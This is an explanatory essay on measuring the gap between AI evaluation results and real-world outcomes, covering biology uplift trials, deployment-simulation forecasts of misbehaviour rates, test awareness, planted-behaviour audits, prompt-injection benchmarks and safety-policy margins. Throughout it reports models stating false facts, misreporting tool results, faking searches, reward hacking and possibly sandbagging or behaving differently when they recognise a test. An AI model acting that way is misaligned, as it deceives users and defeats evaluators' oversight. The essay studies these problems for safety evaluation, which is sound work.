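Leading models outperform experts on written tests of biological knowledge and troubleshooting, which suggests that they could help beginners do dangerous laboratory work. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) tested this in a laboratory. For eight weeks, 153 people with little or no experience worked on five tasks that model the steps of producing a virus from its genetic sequence. The researchers randomly assigned 77 of them to have access to both the internet and the leading models of mid-2025, without the usual safety classifiers. The other 76 had only the internet. Four people with AI (5.2%) and five without it (6.6%) completed the three core tasks.

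Nine successes are too few to measure the effect well. The success rate with AI was 0.79 times the rate without it, with a 95% interval from 0.24 to 2.62. Subject experts and skilled forecasters had predicted success rates of 27% with AI and 12% without, a ratio of 2.25, which lies inside that interval. The trial does contradict their predicted gain of 15 percentage points, since the observed difference was −1.4 points, with an interval of roughly −9 to +6. The forecasters also clearly underestimated how hard the work was, as their figures imply about 21 successes in the AI group.

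The people with AI did better on four of the five individual tasks. For cell culture, 69% of them succeeded, compared with 55% of those without it ($p=0.059$). After seeing the results, Hong and colleagues added an analysis that pooled all the tasks. They estimated that AI multiplies the success rate on a typical task by 1.4, with an interval from 0.74 to 2.62. The trial is therefore consistent with no benefit or a substantial one, but probably not with a benefit much larger than 2.6-fold.

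Hong and colleagues suggest two reasons why written tests might overstate how much AI helps novices. Experts write the test questions, whereas a novice may not know what to ask or notice when an answer is wrong. Novices may also be poor at getting useful answers from a model, and 40% of those with AI in the trial never uploaded an image for a model to examine. This lack of skill could also make the trial understate what better-trained users would achieve. Both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single model.

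### Shared errors in judging lessons

An outside outcome can also reveal errors that every judge shares. Crossed designs cannot detect these errors, which is their main weakness. Hardy and Kim (2026), in *Knowledge without Wisdom*, gave 16 models transcripts of primary-school mathematics lessons and had them rate seven aspects of the teaching. Trained experts had rated the same lessons from video. The data also include a value-added measure for each teacher, which estimates how much more or less the pupils learned in a year than their earlier results predicted.

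The models agreed with one another more than with the experts. Models whose ratings were closer to the experts' did not predict learning gains any better, and their ratings often ran in the opposite direction to the gains. Letting the models vote, or giving more weight to those with better benchmark scores, made the ratings match learning gains less closely. Averaging over judges would therefore have produced a more stable rating that was a worse guide to learning, which is what schools want to know about.

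Hardy and Kim then applied generalizability theory to the squared distance from the outcome instead of to the ratings themselves:

$$e_{cimp}=(X_{cimp}-Y_c)^2.$$

Here $X$ is the rating of lesson $c$ on aspect $i$ by model $m$ with prompt $p$, and $Y_c$ is the learning gain, both on a standard scale. The choice of model and prompt reliably accounted for only 15% of the variation in this error.

Part of the other 85% comes from noise in the estimate of learning, $Y_c$, rather than from the models. The same $Y_c$ enters every model's error for a lesson, so its noise cannot be distinguished from an error that the models share. That noise is probably large, because the estimate covers a year of teaching and each model saw part of one lesson.

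### Predicted and observed rates of misbehaviour

For safety, the most direct comparison comes from OpenAI. Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026), in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, took ChatGPT conversations from users who allow such use and removed identifying details. They cut each conversation off after a user's message and had a new model write the next reply. A judge model counted 20 kinds of misbehaviour in the replies to produce a forecast for each. After the new model's release, the same judge model counted the same kinds of misbehaviour in real conversations.

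The study covers four models in the GPT-5 series and about 1.3 million conversations. For GPT-5.4, the researchers fixed their forecasts before they looked at the real rates, though after the release. The table gives six of the 20 kinds, in cases per 100,000 replies:

| Misbehaviour | Forecast for GPT-5.4 | Observed for GPT-5.4 | Observed earlier for GPT-5.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stating facts it has reason to think false | 127.2 | 322.3 | 267.7 |
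| Presenting uncertain information as certain | 339.0 | 246.8 | 244.0 |
| Misreporting what a tool returned | 198.2 | 206.8 | 65.0 |
| Hateful content | 25.1 | 39.0 | 17.9 |
| Help with violent wrongdoing | 15.9 | 15.9 | 25.0 |
| "Calculator hacking" | 1.7 | 35.2 | 11.0 |

In calculator hacking, the model uses its web browser as a calculator while behaving as though it had searched for something. The simulation's forecast of how often this would happen was too low by a factor of 21. The median error over all 20 kinds of behaviour was a factor of about 1.5. Assuming that GPT-5.4 would behave exactly like GPT-5.2 would also have given a median error of about 1.5, and the study's main statistical test found no overall advantage for the simulation. However, the simulation did better than that assumption on 8 of the 11 kinds whose rates changed by at least half.

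The simulation predicted the direction of large changes better than OpenAI's older tests, which use prompts that had caused trouble before. It was right in 12 of 13 cases, while the older tests were right in 7.

Errors in different categories also cancel in the total. The 20 forecasts sum to 1,222 cases per 100,000 replies, and the observed rates sum to 1,444. A developer who compared only the totals would find a 15% gap and miss the 21-fold error.

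### Why a forecast can be right by accident

Williams and colleagues could partly separate the causes of their errors. Let $r_{\text{old}}$ be the simulated rate for GPT-5.4 on conversations from the time of GPT-5.2, which is the forecast. Let $r_{\text{new}}$ be the simulated rate on GPT-5.4's own conversations, and $r_{\text{real}}$ the observed rate. Then

$$\frac{r_{\text{old}}}{r_{\text{real}}}=\frac{r_{\text{old}}}{r_{\text{new}}}\times\frac{r_{\text{new}}}{r_{\text{real}}}.$$

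The first factor on the right is the error from using old conversations, and the second is the error from an unrealistic simulation. For some categories, one error raised the forecast and the other lowered it. If old conversations double a rate and the simulation halves it, the forecast is correct, and fixing only the simulation would make the forecast twice the true rate.

Using old conversations never caused an error larger than about 2.5-fold, so the simulation must account for at least a factor of eight in the error on calculator hacking. Williams and colleagues suspect the software that generated the simulated replies differed too much from the software in use, and say they have since corrected this.

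The comparison cannot reveal errors in the judge model, because both the forecast and the outcome rely on the same judge's labels. If the judge misses half of all deceptive replies, both rates are half as high as they should be and still match. False alarms can make a forecast look better than it is. Suppose the true rate is 10 in 100,000 and the forecast would have been 1 in 100,000 with an accurate judge, but the judge wrongly flags another 10 per 100,000 in both samples. The rates become 20 and 11, so a tenfold error looks less than twofold.

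The observed rates for ChatGPT also leave out business customers, conversations with attached files, and people who don't share their data. For a typical category, the rate varied more from week to week under one model than from one model to the next, so a single "true" rate is a simplification.

Outside evaluators do not have OpenAI's logs, but they can run the same method on WildChat, a public collection of conversations from 2023 and 2024. Forecasts based on WildChat were off by an average factor of 2.4, compared with 1.75 for those based on recent private data. The WildChat forecasts were right about which of two models was safer 64% of the time, only a little better than chance.

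After incidents with a long-running model inside the company, OpenAI built tests from the failures and reports that improving on those tests led to safer behaviour in production. It also rebuilt its monitoring, so this is weak evidence of how well the tests predict behaviour by themselves.

### How many uses it takes to check a rare failure

A failure in 1 of 100,000 uses happens ten times a day in a product with a million daily uses. Ordinary tests are far too small to find it. If a failure has probability $p$, the chance of seeing none in $n$ independent uses is $(1-p)^n$, which falls to 5% when $n$ is about $3/p$. A test with 500 prompts and no failures therefore only makes rates above about 600 in 100,000 unlikely. For a true rate of 1 in 100,000, the required numbers are:

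| Aim | Uses needed |
|---|---|
| A 95% chance of seeing at least one case | 300,000 |
| A 99.5% chance of seeing at least ten cases | 2 million |
| An 80% chance of telling the rate from 2 in 100,000 | 2.3 million for each model |
| A 95% interval of ±20% around the rate | 9.6 million |

Williams and colleagues used the ten-case standard in their search for new kinds of misbehaviour, assuming that their audit would notice any kind that occurred at least ten times. With about 700,000 conversations, they could expect to find kinds that occur in at least 2.9 of every 100,000 replies.

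The table's figures apply only if the evaluator detects every case. If a judge model catches only half of them, the evaluator needs to sample twice as many uses. If the judge also flags 1 in 10,000 harmless replies, then in a sample of 300,000 replies it will flag about 30 harmless ones and perhaps one or two real cases, so people have to read the flagged replies. Uses by the same person also tend to be alike, which reduces the effective sample size.

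Evaluators can examine fewer conversations if they search where failures are likely. Suppose that failures occur in 1 in 100,000 conversations overall, and that the 1% of conversations on risky subjects contain 90% of them. The failure rate in those conversations is then 90 in 100,000, so a sample of about 3,300 gives a 95% chance of seeing at least one failure. Multiplying the rate found in the sample by 0.01 gives the risky conversations' contribution to the overall rate, but the sample provides no information about failures in the other 99%.

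### When the model recognises the test

Let $a$ be the share of test samples in which a model recognises the test, $r_1$ its rate of misbehaviour in those samples, and $r_0$ its rate in the others. If the model behaves in use as it does in the unrecognised samples, the error of the test is

$$a r_1+(1-a)r_0-r_0=a(r_1-r_0).$$

If a model misbehaves 10% of the time when it doesn't recognise a test and never when it does, a test it recognises half the time will measure a 5% misbehaviour rate. As $a$ approaches 1, the test measures only $r_1$ and gives no information about $r_0$.

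Apollo Research's test of GPT-5.5 illustrates the difficulty. According to OpenAI's system card, a report that accompanies a model's release, the model answered 99.6% of the questions correctly despite an incentive to score below 50%. That figure includes the 52% of samples in which the model showed signs of awareness that it was being tested, and in some of these it identified the test as one of sandbagging. This weakens what otherwise looks like excellent evidence against sandbagging.

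In the other 48% of samples, the model showed no signs of recognising the test, and it answered more than 99% of them correctly even if every wrong answer fell among them. This supports the view that it would have answered the rest honestly even if it had not recognised the test, as long as it did not recognise the test without writing so in its reasoning. An evaluator who treats the signs as accurate but assumes nothing about what the model would otherwise have done in the samples where it recognised the test can conclude only that, without recognition, it would have sandbagged on between 0% and about 52% of all samples. If the model often recognised the test without writing so, the upper limit should be higher.

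The comparison samples, which included no incentive to score badly, showed no signs of test awareness. The incentive seems to have revealed that the scenario was a test, so the two sets of samples differ in awareness as well as in incentive. A better version of the test would need an incentive that is believable to the model.

Test awareness is common in alignment tests. When Williams and colleagues asked a separate copy of GPT-5.2 to sort transcripts into tests and real use, it labelled at least 98.9% of the transcripts from each type of traditional test as tests, compared with 5.4% of real conversations. This shows that a model can tell them apart when asked, but not that it does so unprompted. In their alignment tests, GPT-5.2 reasoned about how it was being overseen in 62% to 76% of samples, compared with 0.12% in real use. On every measure of awareness, the rates in their simulated conversations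 were within a factor of 2.6 of those in real use, which is a strong argument for building tests from real traffic.

Telling a model that it is in use does not reliably convince it. *Sycophancy Towards Researchers Drives Performative Misalignment* (2026) reports that models given such a message still put the probability that they were being tested at 15% to 55%. A more realistic harness helps only partly. In the *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study* (2026), models in such a harness showed fewer spontaneous signs of test awareness, but they still identified many of the sabotage tests when researchers asked them afterwards.

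Awareness can also make a model look worse. *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (2026), which followed a security incident at AISI, distinguishes between recognising an alignment test and believing that the surroundings are simulated. A model that recognises the test may behave better than usual, while one that thinks no real computer is affected may do things it would otherwise avoid. Many transcripts also describe the same services as real in one place and simulated in another. A single share $a$ is therefore a rough summary of what the model believed.

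### Tests with a known answer

Some outcomes, such as a hidden tendency, may never come to light in use, but evaluators can estimate how well their methods detect such things. One team gives a model a known unwanted behaviour, and a second team examines the model without knowing what the behaviour is. The share of planted behaviours that the second team finds is an estimate of its detection rate $d$. The exercise should also include unaltered models, because otherwise a team that flags every model would score perfectly.

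The detection rate determines how reassuring a clean result is. If an evaluator thinks beforehand that a model has a dangerous tendency with probability $\pi$, the probability after a search that finds nothing is

$$\frac{\pi(1-d)}{\pi(1-d)+1-\pi}.$$

With $\pi$ at 10%, a clean result lowers the probability to 5.3% if the team finds half of such tendencies, and to 2.2% if it finds 80%.

Estimating $d$ takes many trials. A team that finds six planted behaviours out of six has shown with 95% confidence only that its detection rate is above 61%. To show that it is above 95%, the team would have to find 59 out of 59.

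In a related test for AI auditors, six tasks from OpenAI's collection of research-debugging problems require a model to rediscover misbehaviour or faulty training environments that researchers had found in real experiments. These cases arose naturally, which makes them more realistic than planted ones. But behaviours that have escaped notice are probably harder to find, so success on these six tasks would overstate the detection rate for undiscovered ones.

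Williams and colleagues' search for new misbehaviour has the same weakness. Their audit would have revealed calculator hacking before the release of GPT-5.1, but that is a single case, and the behaviour was fairly common. Planting a range of rare behaviours in the simulated conversations would test their assumption that the audit detects any behaviour that occurs ten times.

Behaviours planted to test detection may be easier or harder to find than natural ones, and the people searching usually know that there may be something to find. The detection rate therefore applies only to similar behaviours and a similar search effort. Evaluators need separate evidence that dangerous behaviours resemble the planted ones.

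### Applying a measured gap to a new model

Field trials take months, and models change in less time than that. Hong and colleagues' trial ended in August 2025 and used models from that summer, and the newest model in METR's study of patches was Claude Sonnet 4.5. An evaluator who applies such results to a current model has to assume that the gap between test results and outcomes outside the test has stayed roughly the same.

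Even if a new model resembles earlier ones, a few past comparisons can predict the gap between its benchmark score and the real outcome only within a wide range. Suppose a benchmark exceeded the real outcome by an average of 24 points for five earlier models, with a standard deviation of 8 points. If the sixth model resembles the others, a 95% prediction interval for its gap runs from about 0 to 48 points. The sixth model may also differ from the others. In METR's data, the gap seemed to widen by 9.6 points a year, but the standard error was 5.5 points and the trend was much weaker among the leading models alone.

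Better data from real-world use will help only if they measure what the claim is about. Companies already record clicks, completed tasks and returning customers. *Deployment-Relevant Alignment Cannot Be Inferred from Model-Level Evaluation Alone* (2026) argues that these figures show whether a product meets the company's goals but do not validate claims about alignment. For example, a customer who is pleased with a wrong answer may return, and the company's records will count this as a success.

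## Expert estimates, bounds and safety margins

Some errors can't be detected from the evaluator's data, and for some claims no later outcome will reveal them either. Someone still has to decide how far to trust the result. Experts can rate how well a benchmark guards against known faults. Evaluators can check which conclusions hold under every assumption they accept, or roughly estimate the size of each undetected error and add up the estimates. A developer can also leave room for error by acting before a test result reaches the level it worries about.

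### Rating the risks of a benchmark

In *Risk Management for Mitigating Benchmark Failure Modes*, McGregor, Lu and colleagues (2025) present BenchRisk, a system for scoring benchmarks by the precautions their makers take. To build it, they went through the documentation of 26 language-model benchmarks and listed 57 *failure modes*, or ways a benchmark could mislead someone who relies on it for a decision, and 196 *mitigations*, or precautions against them.

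Experts rate the severity of each failure mode from 0 to 1. Its likelihood starts at 1, as if the failure were certain, and each mitigation that the benchmark's makers have adopted cuts the severity, the likelihood or both by a fixed share. Risk is severity times likelihood, and the benchmark earns points for the risk removed:

$$\text{points}_f=S_f\Big[1-\prod_m(1-a_m)(1-b_m)\Big].$$

Here $S_f$ is the initial severity of failure mode $f$, and mitigation $m$ cuts the severity by a share $a_m$ and the likelihood by a share $b_m$. For example, developers might run a benchmark as often as they like and tune their models to it, which has a severity of 0.8. AILuminate restricts evaluation on demand, and the experts judge that this cuts the likelihood by 70%. The risk falls from 0.8 to 0.24, so AILuminate earns 0.56 points. BenchRisk adds up the points within five dimensions and rescales each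 total to run from 0 to 100:

| Benchmark | Longevity | Correctness | Comprehensiveness | Consistency | Intelligibility |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AILuminate | 75 | 77 | 51 | 81 | 86 |
| ARC-AGI-Private | 52 | 76 | 44 | 62 | 69 |
| BBQ | 0 | 66 | 51 | 81 | 47 |
| GPQA | 5 | 70 | 42 | 36 | 60 |
| MMLU | 11 | 36 | 50 | 62 | 39 |

Every benchmark left significant risk in at least one dimension. Longevity, which is resistance to losing value over time, was the weakest. No benchmark except the first two in the table scored above 28 on it, largely because academic researchers publish their test questions so that others can repeat the work. Sixteen benchmarks did nothing to reduce the risk of defining their task too broadly to cover it properly.

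AILuminate's high scores call for some caution because it shares authors with BenchRisk, and BenchRisk's list of failure modes grew out of problems that AILuminate's developers had met. McGregor and colleagues acknowledge that their method may favour the benchmarks they examined first. Raters also disagreed with one another. When five coauthors scored BBQ separately, all five agreed on 117 of the 196 mitigations. Their agreement beyond chance was moderate, at 0.53 on a standard measure.

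A low BenchRisk score means that a benchmark's documentation shows few precautions, not that its error is large. GPQA scores 36 for consistency, yet Epoch AI found that developers' results on GPQA's Diamond subset match independent runs. BenchRisk scores also don't show the direction of error. Contamination raises models' results and broken tasks lower them, but BenchRisk counts both as risk, so nobody can convert its scores into percentage points of error.

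Multiplying the mitigations' effects assumes that each one removes the same share of the remaining risk whatever the others do. Under this assumption, two mitigations that each halve a likelihood leave a quarter of it. But half remains if both work in the same cases, and none remains if each works exactly where the other fails. For instance, keeping the questions secret and keeping the grading program secret both fail if one employee leaks the files for both.

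Expected losses from different failure modes can be added even when the failures are related, but only if the harm from one failure is the same whether or not another occurs. If a benchmark's answers have all leaked, for example, a confusing chart does little further harm. The sum is also a poor guide to the chance that something goes wrong. If ten failure modes each have a 10% chance of occurring, the expected number of failures is one, but the chance of at least one failure is 65% if they are independent and 10% if they always occur together.

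BenchRisk is therefore most useful as a checklist. An evaluator can use it to spot errors that the calculation would otherwise leave out, but still has to find out how large those errors are.

### Conclusions that hold under every accepted reading

An identified set, which contains every answer that remains possible, can also deal with disputed scoring rules. Qin and Tong (2026), in *What Does an Evaluation License?*, define the set as

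$$\mathcal I_q(D,\mathcal F)=\{\,q(V(f;D)) : f\in\mathcal F\,\}.$$

Here $D$ is the recorded evidence, $\mathcal F$ is the collection of scoring rules that reviewers accept, and $V(f;D)$ is the result of applying rule $f$ to the evidence. The answer to question $q$ might be a score, a winner or a full ranking. If every rule gives the same answer, the set has one member and the evidence is enough to answer the question.

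AgentDojo tests whether an agent obeys malicious instructions hidden in the data it reads. Qin and Tong applied five scoring rules to the same attacks on three models. They accepted the first two for their main analysis and treated the other three as disputed. The figures are attack success rates in percent, so lower is better:

| Scoring rule | Status | Claude 3.5 | Gemini 2.0 | GPT-4o-mini |
|---|---|---|---|---|
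| Published average | Accepted | 1.1 | 20.8 | 27.2 |
| Average over all runs | Accepted | 1.1 | 14.1 | 27.2 |
| Average of the common task groups | Disputed | 1.5 | 26.7 | 30.7 |
| Conditional on utility (completing the user's own task) | Disputed | 1.3 | 32.0 | 19.7 |
| Worst task group | Disputed | 3.8 | 66.7 | 57.1 |

Claude resists attacks best under all five rules. Gemini does better than GPT-4o-mini under the published average, but worse under the rule that is conditional on utility. The whole ranking is settled if only the two accepted rules are used. If the disputed rules are included, only Claude's first place is settled, and Gemini's attack rate could be anywhere from 14% to 67%.

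A ranking can change without changing the winner. "Claude, Gemini, GPT-4o-mini" and "Claude, GPT-4o-mini, Gemini" both put Claude first. More generally, when a coarse answer follows from a finer one, the coarse answer can be settled even if the finer one is not. Similarly, if one model leads another by 15 points and no plausible error could change the gap by more than 10, that model is still ahead even if both scores are 20 points too low.

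Even a coarse claim, such as which system wins, can depend on the scoring rule. Qin and Tong also drew ten evaluations at random and could complete the analysis for three, and in all three the winner changed with the rule. On BEIR, a benchmark for search systems, the winner was the same under five rules but not under an exploratory set of 25. Adding rules can enlarge the identified set but not shrink it, so its size depends on which rules the reviewers think of and accept. The set is also computed from the recorded outputs, so it doesn't account for errors in how they were produced, such as a weak harness.

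Most published evaluations do not provide enough evidence for such an analysis. Qin and Tong examined 124 evaluations in a fixed snapshot of Inspect Evals, a community collection that runs on AISI's testing software. They excluded AgentDojo because they had already audited it. For 110 of the 124, they could not reconstruct a past claim. They reviewed 103 of these without first looking at the results. In 47, the available evidence was not tied firmly enough to the claim. Another 35 lacked the results needed for a comparison, and nine lacked the judge's decisions.

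The 110 claims may still be correct, and one snapshot is weak evidence about evaluations elsewhere. Rerunning the published code produces new outputs, so it can't be used to check what the old ones supported. Evaluators could avoid much of the problem by keeping each output, each judge's decision, and the rules for averaging and for handling missing results.

### A bias calculation with invented inputs

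An identified set gives combinations of accepted assumptions that seem unlikely the same standing as those that seem likely. An evaluator can weigh these combinations by giving each bias a probability distribution, as in multiple-bias modelling. The numbers in the following example are invented.

A model solves 40 of 100 test tasks. The target claim is the share of similar real tasks that it would solve honestly, with a good harness, six months from now. The evaluator works in log-odds and assumes that every value within each range is equally likely:

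| Source of error | Invented correction (log-odds) | Average correction | Share of the total variance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sampling | None | 0 | 19% |
| Under-elicitation | 0 to +1.0 | +0.50 | 38% |
| Reward hacking | −0.6 to 0 | −0.30 | 14% |
| Broken tasks | 0 to +0.3 | +0.15 | 3% |
| Difference between test and deployment | −0.4 to +0.4 | 0 | 24% |
| Drift in the served model | −0.1 to +0.1 | 0 | 2% |

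The observed score is $\ln(0.4/0.6)=-0.41$ in log-odds. Adding the average corrections gives

$$-0.41+0.50-0.30+0.15=-0.06,$$

which converts back to about 49%. The sampling variance is $1/(100\times0.4\times0.6)=0.042$, and a uniform range of width $w$ has variance $w^2/12$. If the errors are independent, the total variance is

$$0.042+0.083+0.030+0.008+0.053+0.003=0.219,$$

and its square root is 0.47. Treating the total as roughly normal, the 95% range runs from 0.92 below the estimate to 0.92 above it, or from about 27% to 70%. Sampling error alone would give 31% to 50%.

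The next table changes one thing at a time:

| Assumptions | Estimate | 95% range |
|---|---|---|
| Sampling error only | 40% | 31% to 50% |
| All corrections, independent | 49% | 27% to 70% |
| The same, with 10,000 tasks instead of 100 | 49% | 29% to 68% |
| Under-elicitation from 0 to +2.0 | 61% | 29% to 86% |
| Correlation of +0.5 between under-elicitation and deployment | 49% | 25% to 73% |
| Correlation of −0.5 between under-elicitation and reward hacking | 49% | 30% to 68% |

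Using a hundred times as many tasks barely narrows the range. The assumption about under-elicitation affects it much more, and the wider version of that assumption is plausible. On ARC-AGI-3, OpenAI's two harness changes raised GPT-5.6 Sol's score by about 1.4 in log-odds, if we treat the score as a success rate.

Correlations between corrections can widen or narrow the range. The harness might leave out information that real users would supply, and then the corrections for under-elicitation and deployment would both be large and positive. But a hurried evaluator might use a weak harness and also miss a lot of cheating. The upward correction for the weak harness would then tend to come with a downward correction for the missed cheating, and the two would partly offset each other.

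Without probabilities, the evaluator can only add up the ends of the ranges. The corrections then total between −1.1 and +1.8, so an observed 40% is compatible with anything from 18% to 80%, even before sampling error. The range of 27% to 70% is narrower because it depends on the assumption that the extremes rarely coincide.

If the corrections stay within their ranges, the observed score still supports the claim that the model solves at least 15% of such tasks. The probability that it solves more than half is now about 45%, compared with about 2% if the evaluator had counted only sampling error.

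### The objection that the inputs are guesses

A critic can reply that the range of 27% to 70% only reflects the evaluator's assumptions. Nobody measured the +1.0 for under-elicitation, and +2.0 would have given a different answer. The calculation can also make a guess look like a measurement, and a developer with an interest in the result could choose inputs that keep a model below a threshold.

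The inputs are guesses, but leaving a bias out amounts to assuming with certainty that it is zero. For under-elicitation, zero is the lowest value in the range and would mean that the harness was the best possible. An evaluator who reports 31% to 50% as the whole uncertainty makes that assumption without stating it.

Epidemiologists face the same objection because their bias parameters also have to come from outside the study's main data. *Roadmap for systematic identification and analysis of multiple biases in causal inference* (Wijesuriya, Hughes and colleagues, 2025) lists validation studies, published research and expert opinion as possible sources.

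Wijesuriya and colleagues start by describing the ideal study, one with no missing data or measurement error, and compare each part of the real study with it. In their example, on whether breastfeeding reduces childhood asthma, the comparison shows that the researchers relied on parents' reports and did not measure the mothers' high blood pressure during pregnancy. Wijesuriya and colleagues leave out some biases they expect to be negligible, but they name them and give reasons, so a reader can disagree. Someone evaluating an AI system could likewise compare their test with an ideal one that has sound tasks, a perfect judge and the best harness a user could build.

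Evaluators can also base some of the inputs on data instead of guesses. Auditing a random sample of tasks would narrow the range for broken tasks, reading transcripts would do the same for reward hacking, and repeated runs can measure drift. The range for under-elicitation will remain largely a guess.

An evaluator who distrusts the distributions can instead ask how large an error would change the decision. Raising a success rate from 40% to 50% takes a net correction of +0.41 in log-odds, which multiplies the odds of success by 1.5. Experts may find it easier to judge whether a better set-up could plausibly make that much difference than to supply a whole distribution.

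Publishing the uncorrected score next to the corrected range would answer much of the objection. The uncorrected score stays comparable with other evaluators' results and is harder to manipulate, while the corrected range shows how much depends on judgement. But the 95% attached to that range is only as reliable as the inputs. It does not mean that such ranges have contained the true value 95% of the time in the past.

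### How bias delays detection

When a developer tests successive models for a dangerous capability, an underestimate also means a late warning. Bova, Di Stefano and Han (2024), in *Quantifying Detection Rates for Dangerous Capabilities*, describe this with a theoretical model. They place danger on a single scale, on which the latest AI system has a true level $y_t$. The evaluator's estimate $\hat y$ is the highest level that any test has detected. The *test sensitivity* $r(u)$ is the rate at which the tests detect danger at level $u$. The probability that the estimate is no higher than some level $y$ is then

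$$P(\hat y\le y)=\exp\left(-\int_{y}^{y_t} r(u)\,du\right).$$

This is the probability that every test between $y$ and the true level detects nothing. If the sensitivity is $k$ at every level, the estimate is too low by about $1/k$ on average.

In their illustrations, the scale runs from 0 to 10, the danger threshold is at 5, and the true level rises by 1 in each time step. The last column gives the chance that the tests have still not detected the crossing when the true level reaches 10:

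| Test sensitivity | Average delay, if detected | Chance of missing the crossing |
|---|---|---|
| 2 at every level | 0.5 steps | Under 0.01% |
| 0.5 at every level | 1.5 steps | 8% |
| 2 up to level 6, then 0.1 | Just under 0.5 steps | 9% |
| 0.5 up to level 6, then 0.1 | 1.3 steps | 41% |

Weak tests still catch most crossings if they cover the whole scale, because each further advance gives another chance to detect the crossing. Tests that stop just above the threshold don't provide these later chances. The average delay is shorter in the last row than in the second only because it excludes crossings the tests never detect.

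Bova and colleagues conclude that a fixed budget should cover both tests near the current level of danger and tests for higher levels. Underestimates can accumulate if the evaluator tests only near the current level, since each new set of tests starts from the last estimate. Testing only for the distant threshold gives no warning as systems approach it. They also expect competition to leave developers less time to build tests for more dangerous systems.

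The model leaves out false alarms, which reward hacking or contamination could cause. Its numbers are illustrative, and Bova and colleagues say the sensitivity of real tests is difficult to infer. They looked at evaluations by Apollo Research and METR and found no simple way to convert the published results into sensitivity estimates.

A simpler calculation expresses the error as a delay in months. If an estimate is too low by $b$ and the true value rises by $g$ a month, the warning comes $b/g$ months late. A time horizon estimated at half its true length is one doubling behind. At METR's estimated doubling time of 131 days since 2023, a developer who set a threshold on the time horizon would notice the crossing about four months late.

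### Margins in developers' safety policies

A developer can compensate for late detection by acting on a lower test result. Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) defines Critical Capability Levels, at which a model without safeguards could pose a heightened risk of severe harm. It also provides for alert thresholds, meant to warn if a model may reach a critical level before the next full assessment. The company calls the margin this leaves a "safety buffer" and may adjust the thresholds or test more often if progress speeds up.

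Google DeepMind designed the buffer mainly to cover progress between rounds of tests. In the first version of the framework, from 2024, it aimed to test its models after every sixfold increase in effective compute (a measure of training effort) and every three months of progress in fine-tuning.

Google DeepMind deals with under-elicitation separately. It tries to test models with a suitable harness and enough computing power, and says that evaluations need to be conservative because others may put much more effort into drawing out a capability. The exception is research on AI itself, where it does not expect anyone else to try significantly harder than it does. It does not say in its account of risk assessment how large the allowance for under-elicitation should be. *Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, a review by a member of the research organisation GovAI, criticises the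 company for still relying on internal judgement with limited outside accountability.

OpenAI sets its capability thresholds in its *Preparedness Framework*. The company treats any single elicitation attempt as a lower bound on a model's capability, according to *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a blog post about the 2025 version. This gives the direction of the error but not its size.

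OpenAI's handling of its model Astra shows how a company can allow for error without a numerical margin. On August 7, OpenAI said in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that, based on test results and expert assessments, it could not rule out that the model had critical cyber capabilities. By September 1, after further evaluations, it had concluded in *Path to Astra* that the model met the Critical threshold. Under a "cannot rule out" standard, doubt about a test counts in favour of caution, but how strict the standard is depends on how much evidence the company needs to rule out a capability.

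In August 2026, OpenAI was preparing a new version of the framework, according to eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* (2026). In November, OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* described several layers of protection, including isolated test environments and monitoring. Precautions that apply to every model depend less on an accurate capability score than precautions that start only when a model reaches a capability threshold.

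According to the GovAI review, Anthropic has committed to publishing Risk Reports and, under certain conditions, to seeking external review of them. Outside reviewers could check whether the company's elicitation was good enough, but committing to review does not by itself set a safety margin.

METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) lists full elicitation, which is meant to avoid underestimating a model's capabilities, among the features that company policies share. But none of the commitments described here quantifies the error that remains after elicitation or derives a margin from measured error.

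Deriving one would be possible in principle. Suppose that a developer considers a model dangerous once its true success rate on some set of tasks reaches 50%, which is zero in log-odds. If the developer's tests could understate the model by up to $e$, and its ability rises by $g$ a month with $m$ months until the next test, the alert threshold should be

$$A=0-e-gm.$$

With an invented $e$ of 1.0 and no allowance for progress, the alert comes at a test score of 27%. If ability also rises by 0.3 a month and the next test is three months away, the alert comes at 13%. Such a low threshold will produce false alarms, and each one requires further analysis or a delay by the developer. The threshold would have to be even lower to allow for sampling error.

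The value of $e$ could come from the second-team check that METR proposed in 2024. If the second team raised the scores of ten earlier models by 0.2 to 0.9 in log-odds, a margin of 1.0 would have covered every gain it found, but it would not have covered abilities that both teams missed.
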